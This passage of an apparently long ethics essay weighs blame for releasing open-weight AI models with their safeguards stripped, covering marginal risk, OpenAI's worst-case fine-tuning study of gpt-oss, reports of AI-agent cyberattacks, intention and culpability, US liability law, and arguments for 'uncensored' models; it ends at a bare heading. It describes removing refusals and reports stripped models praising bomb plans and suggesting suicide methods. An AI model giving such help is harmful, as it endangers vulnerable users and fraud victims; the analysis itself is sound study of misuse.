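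In the worked example, suppose six developers release models one after another, and each model raises the attackers' success rate by half a percentage point. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only half a case a year to what was already possible. Together, the six models raise the rate from 2% to 5% and add three cases a year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem and concludes that companies or regulators must first decide how much total risk is tolerable.

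If a developer judges new releases only against earlier ones, the total risk can keep rising. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers this problem especially serious for open weights, because developers can't recall them. Each open release therefore stays in the baseline for the next one.

A company that copies a competitor's carelessness may increase the total risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of AI company policies, points out that accidents, such as a model giving bad health advice, tend to increase with the number of users. A company that drops a safeguard because its rival did exposes its own users to harm that the rival's model was not causing them. One company's decision can also prompt several others to lower their standards at once.

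One remedy is to measure every model against a fixed point in the past. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers do not consistently specify which they use. A fixed baseline reveals the gradual rise, but it is an unfair measure of what one developer did. It would attribute all three extra cases a year to the sixth developer, although the other five models had already added two and a half.

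Anyone judging a release therefore needs both figures. The recent baseline shows how much harm this release added, and the fixed one shows how dangerous the situation has become. Adding half a case to an already intolerable risk makes it worse, and a developer who knows the total can't defend the addition as small while ignoring the risk that was already there.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI made an estimate of this kind before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticize this practice in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, because a determined attacker would alter the model first. They tried to find out how dangerous such an attacker could make gpt-oss.

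The researchers altered the larger model so that it almost never refused, and trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking. They assumed a misuser with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then compared the altered versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" danger level, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

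On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on all the others. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. It was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, but on most of OpenAI's tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss without the extra training. In hacking, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on the practice puzzles, and none of the models, including o3, could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add a small amount of biological risk, and OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to publish.

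The comparison with the other open models is more useful for estimating how much the release added, because criminals could already download those models. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, which the public never had. They meant it as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by tricking the ordinary version. OpenAI could also have cut off such an attacker, because the ordinary version ran on its servers.

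The researchers did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated what gpt-oss added. On the other hand, someone with better data or more elaborate software might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did. The tests measure skill at steps thought to matter, such as correcting a faulty laboratory procedure. They can't measure how many people will attempt an attack or succeed, so they supply only part of what the worked example needs. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although it brought in SecureBio.

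Wallace and colleagues warn that judging open releases by marginal risk alone could produce a boiling-frog problem, in which small increases in risk add up to a large one. They expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach OpenAI's High level. Their finding therefore applies to one model in August 2025, and a developer can't rely on it for a later, more capable model.

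### What reports of misuse can show

Early evidence about cyberattacks was thin. In 2024 NTIA called the marginal risk from open weights unclear and thought hackers might not want to spend time and money adapting open models when they already had methods that worked.

By late 2026 attackers were clearly using open models. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a blog post on attacks that use AI agents, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen AI-assisted attacks rise markedly since September. The attackers use software that directs AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses. Its makers intended it for organisations testing their own defences. The NCSC attributes the attackers' lower costs largely to the wide availability of this software "combined with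 cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide unauthorised access to models that companies host. One of the programs, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. In terms of the worked example, the models may be adding harm mainly by increasing the number of attempts. A test that measures only whether a model can do something new would miss this. Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate for software vulnerabilities also needs revising, because it rested partly on the lack of any known misuse.

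The evidence is recent. Only three weeks before the post, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities.

We can't tell from the NCSC's findings, as Martin reports them, how much of the rise is due to stripped models. The findings don't separate attacks that used open models from attacks that used resold access to closed ones, and none of them refers to stripped models. They also don't include an estimate of how many attacks would have happened if the attackers had had the new software but no open models.

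These attackers also may not have needed a stripped model. In OpenAI's hacking tests, gpt-oss never refused, even in its original form, and o3 refused only 0.7% of the time. Those tests were practice exercises, and a model may be more cautious when a request names a real target. But a request to find a weakness looks much the same whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it, so a model that helps honest security testers will often help attackers too. If the original models would have helped these attackers, some of the harm traces back to the developers who published capable models, and very little to the modifiers, because the refusals they removed would not have been triggered.

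10a Labs' survey offers more direct evidence about modifiers. It found hundreds of apparently malicious applications built on their work, but it doesn't show how much harm those applications have done. Until someone links particular attacks to particular models, the best way to estimate what a modifier adds is to look at how reliably the original model refuses that kind of request. By that standard, a modifier probably adds little to automated searches for software flaws, and much more to misuse that ordinary models consistently refuse to assist.

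### "Someone else would have released it"

Modifiers can respond to any estimate of the harm they added by saying that someone else would have published the same thing. This is partly a factual claim, and it is more plausible for some releases than for others. Modifiers now publish hundreds of stripped models a month, and NTIA cites a 2023 study in which removing one model's safety training cost less than $200. If a popular chatbot has just come out, somebody will very probably strip it within days. The claim is less plausible for a laboratory that publishes an unusual biological design tool, because there may be no other team with the data and skill to build one that year. Even when a substitute is certain, the delay before it arrives matters. In the worked example, the release adds one victim during the four months before the equivalent model arrives.

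If the substitute would have appeared on the same day and been just as easy to use, however, the release's marginal contribution is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case by Frances Howard-Snyder that shows the limits of what this proves. Franz, an SS officer, tortures a prisoner to death. If he had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have tortured the prisoner in the same way and at the same time.

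The prisoner would have suffered the same harm without Franz, but Franz still killed him. Howard-Snyder says that Hans's readiness to step in "in no way diminishes Franz's wrongdoing". As in her example of the assassin Sassan, the presence of a ready substitute doesn't turn doing harm into allowing it. The case also shows that marginal contribution measures how much harm someone added, not whether they took part in it.

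Someone who judges acts purely by their consequences may disagree, because on their view Franz's act made the world no worse. They would instead condemn his character, or the organisation that kept a supply of torturers ready. That position is consistent, but it has trouble explaining the prisoner's complaint against Franz in particular, which is surely that Franz tortured him.

Having a ready substitute doesn't cancel the part that Franz or a modifier plays in a harm. The two are otherwise not much alike, since Franz inflicts the pain himself, on a man in front of him, while the modifier supplies a model to strangers who may do nothing wrong. If a fraudster uses a modifier's copy to write the emails that empty someone's bank account, the modifier contributed to that fraud, even though a hundred other copies would have served. Gardner takes the same view of the case of the burglar who could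 have managed without the borrowed tools.

If a stripped model has an honest use and adds almost nothing to what criminals can already do, publishing it takes less justification than if it were the first of its kind. This reasoning doesn't help Franz, because he isn't pursuing an honest purpose with harm as a side effect. A low marginal contribution is therefore best understood as reducing the justification a releaser needs. It doesn't show that the releaser had no part in the harm.

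Taken further, the excuse leaves harm that nobody has to answer for. In the worked example, the first developer says its model added only one case, because the equivalent model was coming in four months. The second developer says its model added nothing, because the first was already public. Each claim is correct by its own comparison, but without either model there would have been three fewer cases that year, so neither developer accounts for two of the victims.

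A LessWrong forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, objects to the whole practice on related grounds. It argues that the few companies building the most advanced AI should agree not to create unacceptable risks instead of each pointing to the others. The post estimates that with three to ten such companies, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A reader replied with a counterexample in which three developers are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of disaster is 99.2% with all three at work and 96% with only two, so each developer adds just 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total.

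The reader's arithmetic is right, but it strengthens the post's complaint. A sole developer's 80% risk would be indefensible. With two equally reckless rivals, the same developer adds only 3.2 percentage points to the total risk, but its own conduct is no safer. An excuse that gets stronger as others behave worse can't be a full defence. According to the New Statesman, Derek Parfit responded to a similar puzzle about torturers by judging what the people involved do together, although Jeff McMahan notes that this solution is disputed.

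The releaser's excuse may also depend on whether the substitute influenced their decision. A modifier who rushes to publish within hours of a new model's release in order to be first is trying to make a difference, and can hardly plead that they made none. Someone who would have held back if others had agreed to do the same can more honestly use that excuse, especially if they tried to get that agreement.

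## Establishing what the releaser intended and foresaw

Someone can deliberately remove a model's safeguards without deliberately causing what users then do with it. If a landlord takes away a stair gate because it is awkward to open, and a tenant's toddler then falls, he has removed the gate deliberately but has not deliberately made her fall. He may still deserve blame, especially if he knew that a family with a toddler had moved in.

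A person who removes a model's refusals intends it to answer every request. She may also foresee, without intending, that some fraudsters will use its answers to take people's savings. Philosophers disagree about how much the difference between intending and foreseeing harm matters, and about whether it affects what she is morally permitted to do or only what we should think of her.

### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

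Intention matters most under the doctrine of double effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces to Thomas Aquinas's defence of killing in self-defence. According to the doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The usual illustration is a pair of bombers. One attacks a military target, knowing the blast will kill civilians nearby. The other kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's morale. Many people think only the first attack can be permissible, even if the deaths are equally certain in both cases.

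Traditional versions of the doctrine of double effect set four conditions. The act must not be wrong in itself, the person must not intend the harm, the harm must not be the means to the good effect, and the good must outweigh the harm. Plausible versions also require the person to look for less harmful alternatives. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce it.

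A modifier who wants to help security researchers, and merely foresees that some users will commit fraud, meets the conditions about intention and means, because the researchers would benefit just as much if nobody committed fraud. But a doctor who treats kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine does wrong even if she only wants to relieve the pain, because pain relief is far too small a good to justify the death. A modifier can fail in the same way, or by ignoring a safer alternative, for instance if she publishes the model to everyone when she could have given it to researchers she knew with some extra paperwork.

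### How close a harm must be to count as intended

The doctrine works only if we can distinguish what people intend from what they merely foresee, and people can describe their own aims very narrowly. Michael Moore (2012), in *Four Friendly Critics*, notes that philosophers usually trace this "problem of closeness" to Philippa Foot's 1967 article. Foot imagined a party of cavers trapped behind a fat man who is stuck in the mouth of the cave. They blow him up with dynamite, then explain that they never intended to kill him, only to blow him to pieces. Foot thought this ridiculous, because the two events are too close for anyone to intend one without the other. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that even a bomber who targets civilians to damage morale could say that he needs them only to seem dead until the war is over.

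Moore discusses several attempts to say how closely a result must be tied to an intended act to count as intended too. Some philosophers count it as intended if we can't conceive of the act without it, as we can't conceive of a beheading without a death. Alison Hills concedes that someone could intend to behead a man without intending to kill him, but argues that hardly anyone does, because the death becomes part of their plans. William FitzPatrick asks whether the intended event constitutes the harm, and admits that the answer will sometimes be vague. Moore takes some comfort from Thomas Nagel, who kept using the distinction between intending and foreseeing even though he acknowledged having no very satisfying solution to this problem.

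These tests give a fairly clear answer for one part of a model release. Suppose a modifier advertises a model that "answers anything", then says she never intended it to explain how to run a scam. Her excuse is much like the cavers', since explaining a scam is part of answering anything. But the victim's loss is not close in this way, because a user has to decide to commit the fraud, and the victim has to believe the lie and send the money. If none of this happens, the modifier has still achieved what she set out to do, so she intends to supply the help but doesn't intend the harm.

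Another modifier may have removed the refusals because the original model would not discuss drug doses with nurses. If he would gladly have kept the refusals about fraud, then even the model's help with fraud is an unintended side effect.

Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem by asking whether the person deliberately involves the victims in something to further a purpose that depends on their involvement. He called this direct agency and thought it needed more justification, even when the harm itself is of no use to the person. The bomber who attacks morale involves the civilians directly, whether he needs them dead or only apparently dead. Victims of fraud usually play no part in a modifier's plans. But someone who adapts an image generator to produce sexual pictures of a particular actress has involved her directly, even if he thinks of it as harmless fun. On Quinn's view, releasing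 that model is harder to justify than releasing a general-purpose one that causes equally serious harm as a side effect.

We should also be wary of our own judgments about what a releaser intended, because experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe suggest that people more readily call a result intentional when they disapprove of it.

### Whether intention makes the release wrong

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that the doctrine of double effect confuses whether an act is permissible with whether the person who does it is bad. She thought that intention bears only on the second question. She imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory that stands near a children's hospital. She thought it would be very odd to reply that this depends on whether he would be aiming at the factory or at the children. A sensible adviser would ask how much the factory matters to the war and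 how many children would die.

T. M. Scanlon reached a similar conclusion in *Intention and Permissibility*, writing that nobody, to his knowledge, has satisfactorily explained why the difference between intending and foreseeing should matter morally. He also uses a case of Thomson's against the doctrine of double effect. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one, and most people think diverting it is permissible. In Thomson's variation, the side track loops back towards the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits the one person and stops. Hitting him is now a means of saving the others, yet diverting the trolley still seems permissible.

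In his 2008 book *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon separates judgments of permissibility, meaning and blame. As Wołk defines them, permissibility concerns what people can justify to others, meaning concerns what an act expresses about the person's moral concern, and blame concerns when criticism is warranted. In a review also titled *Moral Dimensions*, Grover summarises the book as claiming that permissibility "rarely" depends on a person's reasons for acting, whereas meaning does, and meaning is what bears on blame. Rickless similarly claims that the enemy's malice distorts our judgment of the safety-net case.

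Wołk describes the doctrine that Scanlon attacks as an absolutist version, in which permissibility depends only on intention. A more moderate version holds only that intended harm needs a stronger justification than foreseen harm. The looping track case is less of a problem for this version, because saving five lives may be justification enough. Defenders also challenge the critics to explain what is wrong with bombing civilians to break morale if the pilot's aim is irrelevant. The critics can answer that armies are allowed to endanger civilians only because they need to destroy military targets, and that whether this reason applies depends on what the bombs will hit, whatever the pilot wants.

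Thomson and Scanlon seem largely right about model releases. Suppose a moderator at a hosting site finds two identical stripped models, one uploaded by a researcher and the other by someone who hopes people will use it for fraud. The files endanger the same people to the same degree and are equally useful to honest users. If that usefulness justifies leaving the researcher's file up, the potential victims have no more reason to fear the other one. The uploader's intention still matters indirectly, because someone who wants fraud will probably go on to advise fraudsters or publish a version that suits them better. Scanlon accepts that intentions can matter as a guide to what people will do.

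The two sides are much closer on blame than on permissibility. Quinn defended a version of double effect, but he thought that blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how hard a right is to override. Scanlon also treats a person's reasons as central to blame. Moore treats wrongdoing and culpability as separate components of blameworthiness. So we can compare how culpable two releasers are without first settling whether intention can make a release wrong.

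### Four levels of culpability

Legal vocabulary for states of mind is more precise than everyday speech. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for American criminal laws, distinguishes four levels, which are also useful in judging blame.

A person acts with purpose if they are trying to bring about the harm, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. They act with knowledge if they are practically certain that the harm will follow, whether or not they want it. They act recklessly if they consciously take a substantial risk without a good enough reason, and negligently if they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person in their position would have noticed.

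Recklessness depends on a person's reasons for taking a risk as well as their awareness of it. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die knows she is risking a life, but she isn't reckless, because the risk is worth taking and she takes it for the patient's sake. A releaser usually imposes a risk on strangers who get nothing in return, so the releaser's reasons have to be good enough to justify the risk to those strangers.

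Whether a releaser knows that her model will cause harm can depend on how many people use it. In the earlier illustration, 10,000 downloads made at least one case of serious misuse likely but not practically certain, whereas with 100,000 the releaser knows that somebody will be hurt, though her attitude to the victims may be the same. For a popular model, it is therefore more useful to ask whether she had good enough reasons for the release than whether she was certain of harm.

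A releaser can also avoid finding out about a danger. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers on criminal liability for generative AI, defines wilful blindness as deliberately avoiding facts that would make one's conduct unlawful, and says that prosecutors can sometimes use it to prove the required state of mind. The moral equivalent is wilful ignorance, in which a person suspects a danger and could easily check, but doesn't because they would rather not know. This differs from negligence, in which the suspicion never arises.

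### Five people who publish the same model

Suppose five people each publish a copy of the same model, with its safeguards removed and the same neutral description, on a site that pays a small fee for each download. Each copy gets 10,000 downloads. Researchers learn something useful from every copy, and two users of each copy cheat old people out of their savings, which they couldn't have done without that copy. The five people differ only in what they thought and wanted.

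Anton's purpose in publishing his copy was to make people lose their money, and he thought the frauds likely. Blomberg's principle applies to him in full, so he is to blame for the frauds as well as for publishing the model. Hardly any theory would excuse him, but theories differ on whether his act was wrong. If the benefit to research was great enough to justify the release, Thomson and Scanlon would have to say that Anton did something permissible for a vile reason. The doctrine of double effect implies that he acted wrongly even then.

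Bea wanted the fees. She knew that fraudsters were among her most eager customers and didn't care. She can say that she never intended the frauds, since a fraudster who downloaded the model and then lost interest would have earned her just as much. This defence weakens if she expected her customers to come back for the next version. Fraudsters who make no money have little reason to return, so her plan then relied on some of the frauds succeeding, and the victims' losses became part of her means of earning fees. Even if the losses were only a side effect, a small fee comes nowhere near justifying the risk to strangers' savings.

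Bea probably deserves a little less blame than Anton, because he wanted the victims to suffer and she was merely indifferent to them. Someone who values blame mainly for its effects might blame Bea more, because people who act for money tend to respond to disapproval more than people who act from malice.

Carl studies online fraud. He tested the model, estimated that it might lead to about two serious cases, and published it because he thought that research using it would prevent many more. He understood the risk better than any of the others, but he was reckless only if he lacked a good enough reason to take it. If he could have enabled the same research by giving the model to a few colleagues, he was reckless, though his motive makes him less blameworthy than Bea. If publishing was the only way to enable the research and the benefit was large, he may have done nothing wrong. How large the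 benefit has to be depends on the moral theory. Someone who only compares outcomes will accept the release if it prevents more fraud than it causes, but someone who thinks doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it will require a considerably larger benefit.

Dora suspected that the model she planned to release would help fraudsters. A friend offered to spend an afternoon testing it, but Dora said no because she didn't want to learn anything that would make her feel obliged to hold it back. She didn't know how dangerous the model was, but she was at least reckless, because she chose not to find out and took a risk she suspected was serious.

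Whether Dora is as bad as someone who knew the danger depends largely on what she would have done with the test results. If she would have published anyway, she cared no more about the victims than someone who read the results and went ahead, and her ignorance is no excuse. If a bad result would have stopped her, she cares more about other people than that person does, though she protected herself from having to act on that concern. Either way, she deserves more blame than Carl, provided he had looked for a safer way to do his research. Carl knew more about the danger, so greater awareness doesn't always mean greater blame.

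Emil is a hobbyist who enjoyed the technical puzzle. It never occurred to him that anyone would misuse the model. If a reasonable person in his position would have thought of it, he was negligent. Theories disagree most about people like him. Michael Zimmerman holds that people are to blame for what they do in ignorance only if they are to blame for being ignorant, which requires them to have knowingly done something wrong earlier. Emil did not, so on this view he is blameless. On Clarke's view, as applied to omissions, it matters whether Emil was less attentive than could fairly be expected of someone with his abilities and experience.

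Zimmerman's condition seems too generous here. We criticise people for not thinking of others, as when a man plays loud music at midnight without considering his neighbours, and we don't first check whether he had earlier decided to be thoughtless. Failing to think of the victims can itself show a lack of concern for them, but it is a smaller fault than thinking of them and going ahead. Emil deserves mild blame if he is a newcomer, and much more if he works in computer security and has spent years watching people misuse software.

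### Aiding and inducing wrongdoing in American law

American courts face a comparable problem when a product serves both honest customers and criminals. Freshfields' *What exactly is Aiding and Abetting anyway* begins by comparing a driver who picks up bank robbers through an app, and is told nothing about their plan, with a driver waiting outside the bank in the getaway car. Only the getaway driver is aiding the robbery. The hard cases fall in between, where the supplier knows that some customers are criminals but treats them like everyone else.

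In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), film studios and other copyright holders sued two companies whose free software let people copy music and films from one another's computers. The Supreme Court held that someone who distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringements that result. Clear statements or other active steps must show that purpose. Knowing that people will use the product illegally is not enough. The Court found substantial evidence of an unlawful purpose and sent the case back to the lower courts.

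In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed by an ISIS member in a Turkish nightclub sued social media companies whose platforms ISIS had used. Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) reports that the US Supreme Court defined aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The companies had given ISIS the same service as their other users, and the Court ruled in their favour.

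Lower courts then disagreed about how far plaintiffs had to show intention. In 2025 the Supreme Court put more stress on intention when it rejected Mexico's lawsuit against American gunmakers, whose weapons reach drug cartels through dishonest dealers. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), the gunmakers had to have taken part in the illegal sales and wished to bring them about. Mexico had plausibly alleged that they knew such sales took place and could do more to stop them, but not that they wanted the sales to succeed.

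The Court contrasted the gunmakers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that supplied a small-town doctor with morphine. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but Direct Sales sold this one at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him special discounts and pressed him to buy more, even though the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. The Court upheld the pharmacy's conviction in 1943.

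Two rulings in 2026 narrowed liability further. In *Cox v. Sony*, the Supreme Court reversed a billion-dollar verdict that music companies had won against an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were copying music illegally. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that this kind of copyright liability now requires the provider to have induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Two justices agreed with the result but thought the Court had ruled out other kinds of liability without good reason. According to the report, the decision will probably make it harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' infringements. In *Cisco v. Doe*, the Court rejected claims that a technology company had aided human rights abuses in China. White &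 Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* shows that the ruling depended on whether two particular statutes permitted such claims, so it has little bearing on intention.

Few of the five releasers would be liable under these rules. Anton had the required purpose, but he kept it to himself and released the model in the ordinary way, so a court would have little evidence of it. Bea could be liable if she had tried to attract fraudsters or designed the model for them. Carl, Dora and Emil would probably not be liable for aiding or inducing the frauds, because none of them was trying to make the frauds succeed.

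They may still be to blame. In the gunmakers' case, the Court remarked that failures to act rarely amount to aiding and abetting "even if in some sense blameworthy". A statute also protected the gunmakers from claims of ordinary negligence, as The Volokh Conspiracy notes, so the Court never had to decide whether they had been careless.

American law also has grounds for liability that don't require purpose. Prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pinto cars killed three people, although the jury acquitted the company. Just Security describes the present risk of such charges for AI developers as low, but suggests that a developer could face them after ignoring repeated, credible warnings of specific and serious harm that feasible safeguards would have reduced.

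### What counts as evidence

We have to infer releasers' intentions from what they say and do. Marketing is often the clearest evidence. One of the companies in *Grokster* drafted an advertisement asking users of Napster, a rival service facing a court order over illegal copying, what they would do to "get around" a shutdown. A modifier who promotes a model on a forum for fraudsters, with a phishing email as a sample of its work, makes a similar appeal. The word "uncensored" on its own is much weaker evidence, because it also attracts novelists and security researchers. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about guns with Spanish names, which might appeal to cartels but also to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans.

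How releasers treat particular users can reveal even more about their intentions. Just Security compares Backpage, a website full of prostitution advertisements, with the delivery company FedEx. Backpage's staff rewrote illegal advertisements to disguise them and coached customers on getting past the site's own rules, and a jury convicted three of its officers. Prosecutors alleged that FedEx kept delivering for illegal online pharmacies after official warnings, but FedEx gave them the same service as anyone else, and the prosecutors dropped the case during the trial. A modifier who helps a user make scam emails more convincing is behaving like Backpage, but one who fixes a fault that affects everybody is not.

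Just Security also lists deliberately configuring a model to bypass safety filters as something prosecutors might treat as evidence of purpose. This is reasonable if the configuration mainly helps criminals, but most models without safeguards also have legitimate uses. Which refusals the modifier kept is better evidence of intent. Someone who removed refusals about medicine and sex but kept those about weapons was evidently trying to limit the harm, while someone who removed only the refusals about fraud would need to explain why. Removing all refusals is ambiguous, since it may show indifference or may just have been easier. A company that trains its model to protect the company's own reputation, but not to protect strangers from fraud, can't easily claim that it didn't know how to train refusals.

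Ignored warnings are good evidence of knowledge but weaker evidence of purpose. In one California case, two large dogs killed a neighbour after about thirty earlier incidents and repeated advice to muzzle them. This history made it hard for their owner to claim she was unaware of the danger, but it didn't show that she wanted the neighbour dead. The timing of a warning also matters. A modifier who learns of misuse only after thousands of people have downloaded the weights can still reconsider before publishing the next version. If, after credible reports of harm, the modifier publishes a more capable version without any other change, this suggests that they had accepted the harm all along or had come to accept it.

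Skipped tests are the hardest evidence to interpret, because Dora and Emil both skipped them. It helps to know what the test would have cost, whether others in the same position usually run it, and whether anyone proposed it. A small team that tested nothing may simply have lacked money. A team that carefully measured the model's skill at mathematics and coding, but left out the standard tests for dangerous uses, is more likely to have been avoiding the answer. Active steps to stay ignorant are even stronger evidence. StreamCast, one of the companies in *Grokster*, turned down another firm's offer to help monitor illegal copying, then blocked the internet addresses of those it suspected of monitoring its network. It would have had no reason to block them if it just hadn't thought about illegal copying.

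## Testing the reasons given for the release

Someone who knowingly puts other people at risk is reckless only if the reasons for doing so aren't good enough. People who publish models without safeguards usually have reasons, some of them strong. A judge has to decide how much each reason justifies, because a reason that justifies loosening one safeguard for some users may not justify removing every safeguard for everyone.

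### The case for uncensored models

Eric Hartford's blog post *Uncensored Models* (May 2023) makes the best-known case for releasing such models. Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, publishes versions of other developers' models with the safeguards removed. He starts from disagreement about values. Many open models of the time had learned from ChatGPT's answers, so they refused what ChatGPT refused, and he thought those refusals reflected American popular culture and a progressive political outlook. He argues that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve their own model, and that there is no reason why OpenAI's idea of good behaviour should govern them all.

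He also argues that safeguards block legitimate uses. A novelist may need characters who torture and murder, adults may want erotic stories, and a curious person may want to know how a bomb works without intending to build one. He appeals to ownership as well: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." His toaster and car already do what he wants, and he sees no reason why a model on his own machine should be different. Finally, he makes the technical argument that people who want to build their own safeguards into a model need to start from one that doesn't already contain somebody else's.

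Hartford thinks popular public chatbots should resist dangerous questions. In 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, a critical report on his work, he says that whoever runs a service should set its safeguards, so that a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood can each have an AI that suits them.

Others worry more that a few people will control powerful AI. Nous Research, a group that builds open models, published the essay *Open Source AI Ethics* before the 2024 American election. It asks readers on the left to imagine Donald Trump controlling powerful AI, and readers on the right to imagine Kamala Harris doing so. Even people who trust those in charge today have to consider who will replace them. The essay also argues that if outsiders can't examine a model's weights, safety research depends on the goodwill of two or three companies. In NPR's *These AI models are free,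 private, and will never say 'no'*, the developer of a program for removing safeguards warns that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structures forever".

### Where the case is weakest

Hartford asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to rebut his post and then to answer its own rebuttal. He published both replies in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. One objection is that if every interest group deserves a model, extremists do too. Another is that a toaster is a poor comparison, because an AI model can affect many people besides its owner. In Hartford's defence, GPT-4 answered that we let people drive cars and punish those who break the rules. But we also require drivers to have licences and manufacturers to fit brakes, so the example is at least as good an argument for safeguards as against them.

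The comparison with tools is also weak because a model, unlike a knife, can encourage its user to do harm. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at an American counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that some stripped models cheerfully praise a plan to build a bomb, and he fears the effect on someone who has nobody else to talk to. When 404 Media's reporter asked one of Hartford's models about suicide, it first gave a helpline number but suggested methods when he insisted. A suicidal person could be influenced by such a reply, and so isn't simply an owner using a tool.

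The argument from disagreement about values supports removing only the refusals that people dispute. Christians, Muslims, Democrats and Republicans disagree about abortion, blasphemy and sex, and a single company's answers shouldn't bind them all. But hardly any of them think a model should help someone defraud a pensioner, so their disagreement is no reason to remove refusals to help with fraud.

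Hartford wants to leave safeguards to service providers, which also assumes that there is a provider. A charity that runs a chatbot can add its own safeguards to a stripped model, but someone who downloads the same model at home has no provider to add them. His technical argument therefore supports giving such models to people who will build safeguards, a much smaller group than everyone who can download them.

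### Four questions for any reason

These difficulties suggest four questions to ask about any reason for a release:

1. Is the benefit real? There should be evidence that honest users lose something because of the safeguard and would regain it without it.
2. Does the benefit need the safeguard gone for everyone? The releaser might loosen only the refusals that cause the trouble, or let the few people who need an unrestricted model alter their own copies.
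3. Would a narrower release achieve it? The releaser could give the model to people they have checked, or run it as a service and keep the weights.
4. Do those who gain differ from those put at risk? A mountaineer may take a large risk for the sake of the view, but may not impose the same risk on the village below.

A reason for releasing a model fails if the benefit it cites isn't real. If the benefit is real but a narrower release would deliver most of it, only the remainder counts in favour of a wider release. For example, if a public release would help 1,000 security teams and a release to vetted users would help 900 of them, the releaser has to weigh the gain to the other 100 against all the extra harm from making the model public. The benefit must be larger still if the people who gain are not the people at risk, particularly if releasing the model counts as doing harm.

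### Fiction and private control

The wish to write freely on one's own computer passes this test for some uses. The benefit is real, since ordinary models refuse to help with scenes found in books that any bookshop sells. Limiting the release to approved users wouldn't achieve the purpose, because a company could hardly ask people to prove that they are novelists, and many of them would rather not have a company read their erotic fiction.

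But only some safeguards get in a novelist's way. A modifier can publish a model that writes about murder and sex but still refuses to give working instructions for a poison or to produce sexual material about children or real people. The novelist loses very little, because a poisoning scene doesn't need a recipe that works. With those limits, the release puts few outsiders at risk, so a fairly modest benefit can justify it. A fairly modest benefit can also justify releasing a model that is too weak to help much with any crime.

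Removing every refusal fails the test because the writer gains almost nothing from the extra step, while the people whom fraudsters and poisoners target bear the risk. Hartford's curious reader is a harder case, since wanting to know how to build a bomb is different from building one. But people who intend to build one can use the same file, and satisfying curiosity is a small benefit compared with the risk to other people's lives.

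The same approach works for medicine. If a model refuses nurses' questions about drug doses, someone modifying it can loosen its refusals about medicine, or a hospital can run a less restricted version for its staff. Neither option requires releasing a model to the public that also helps with fraud.

### Security work

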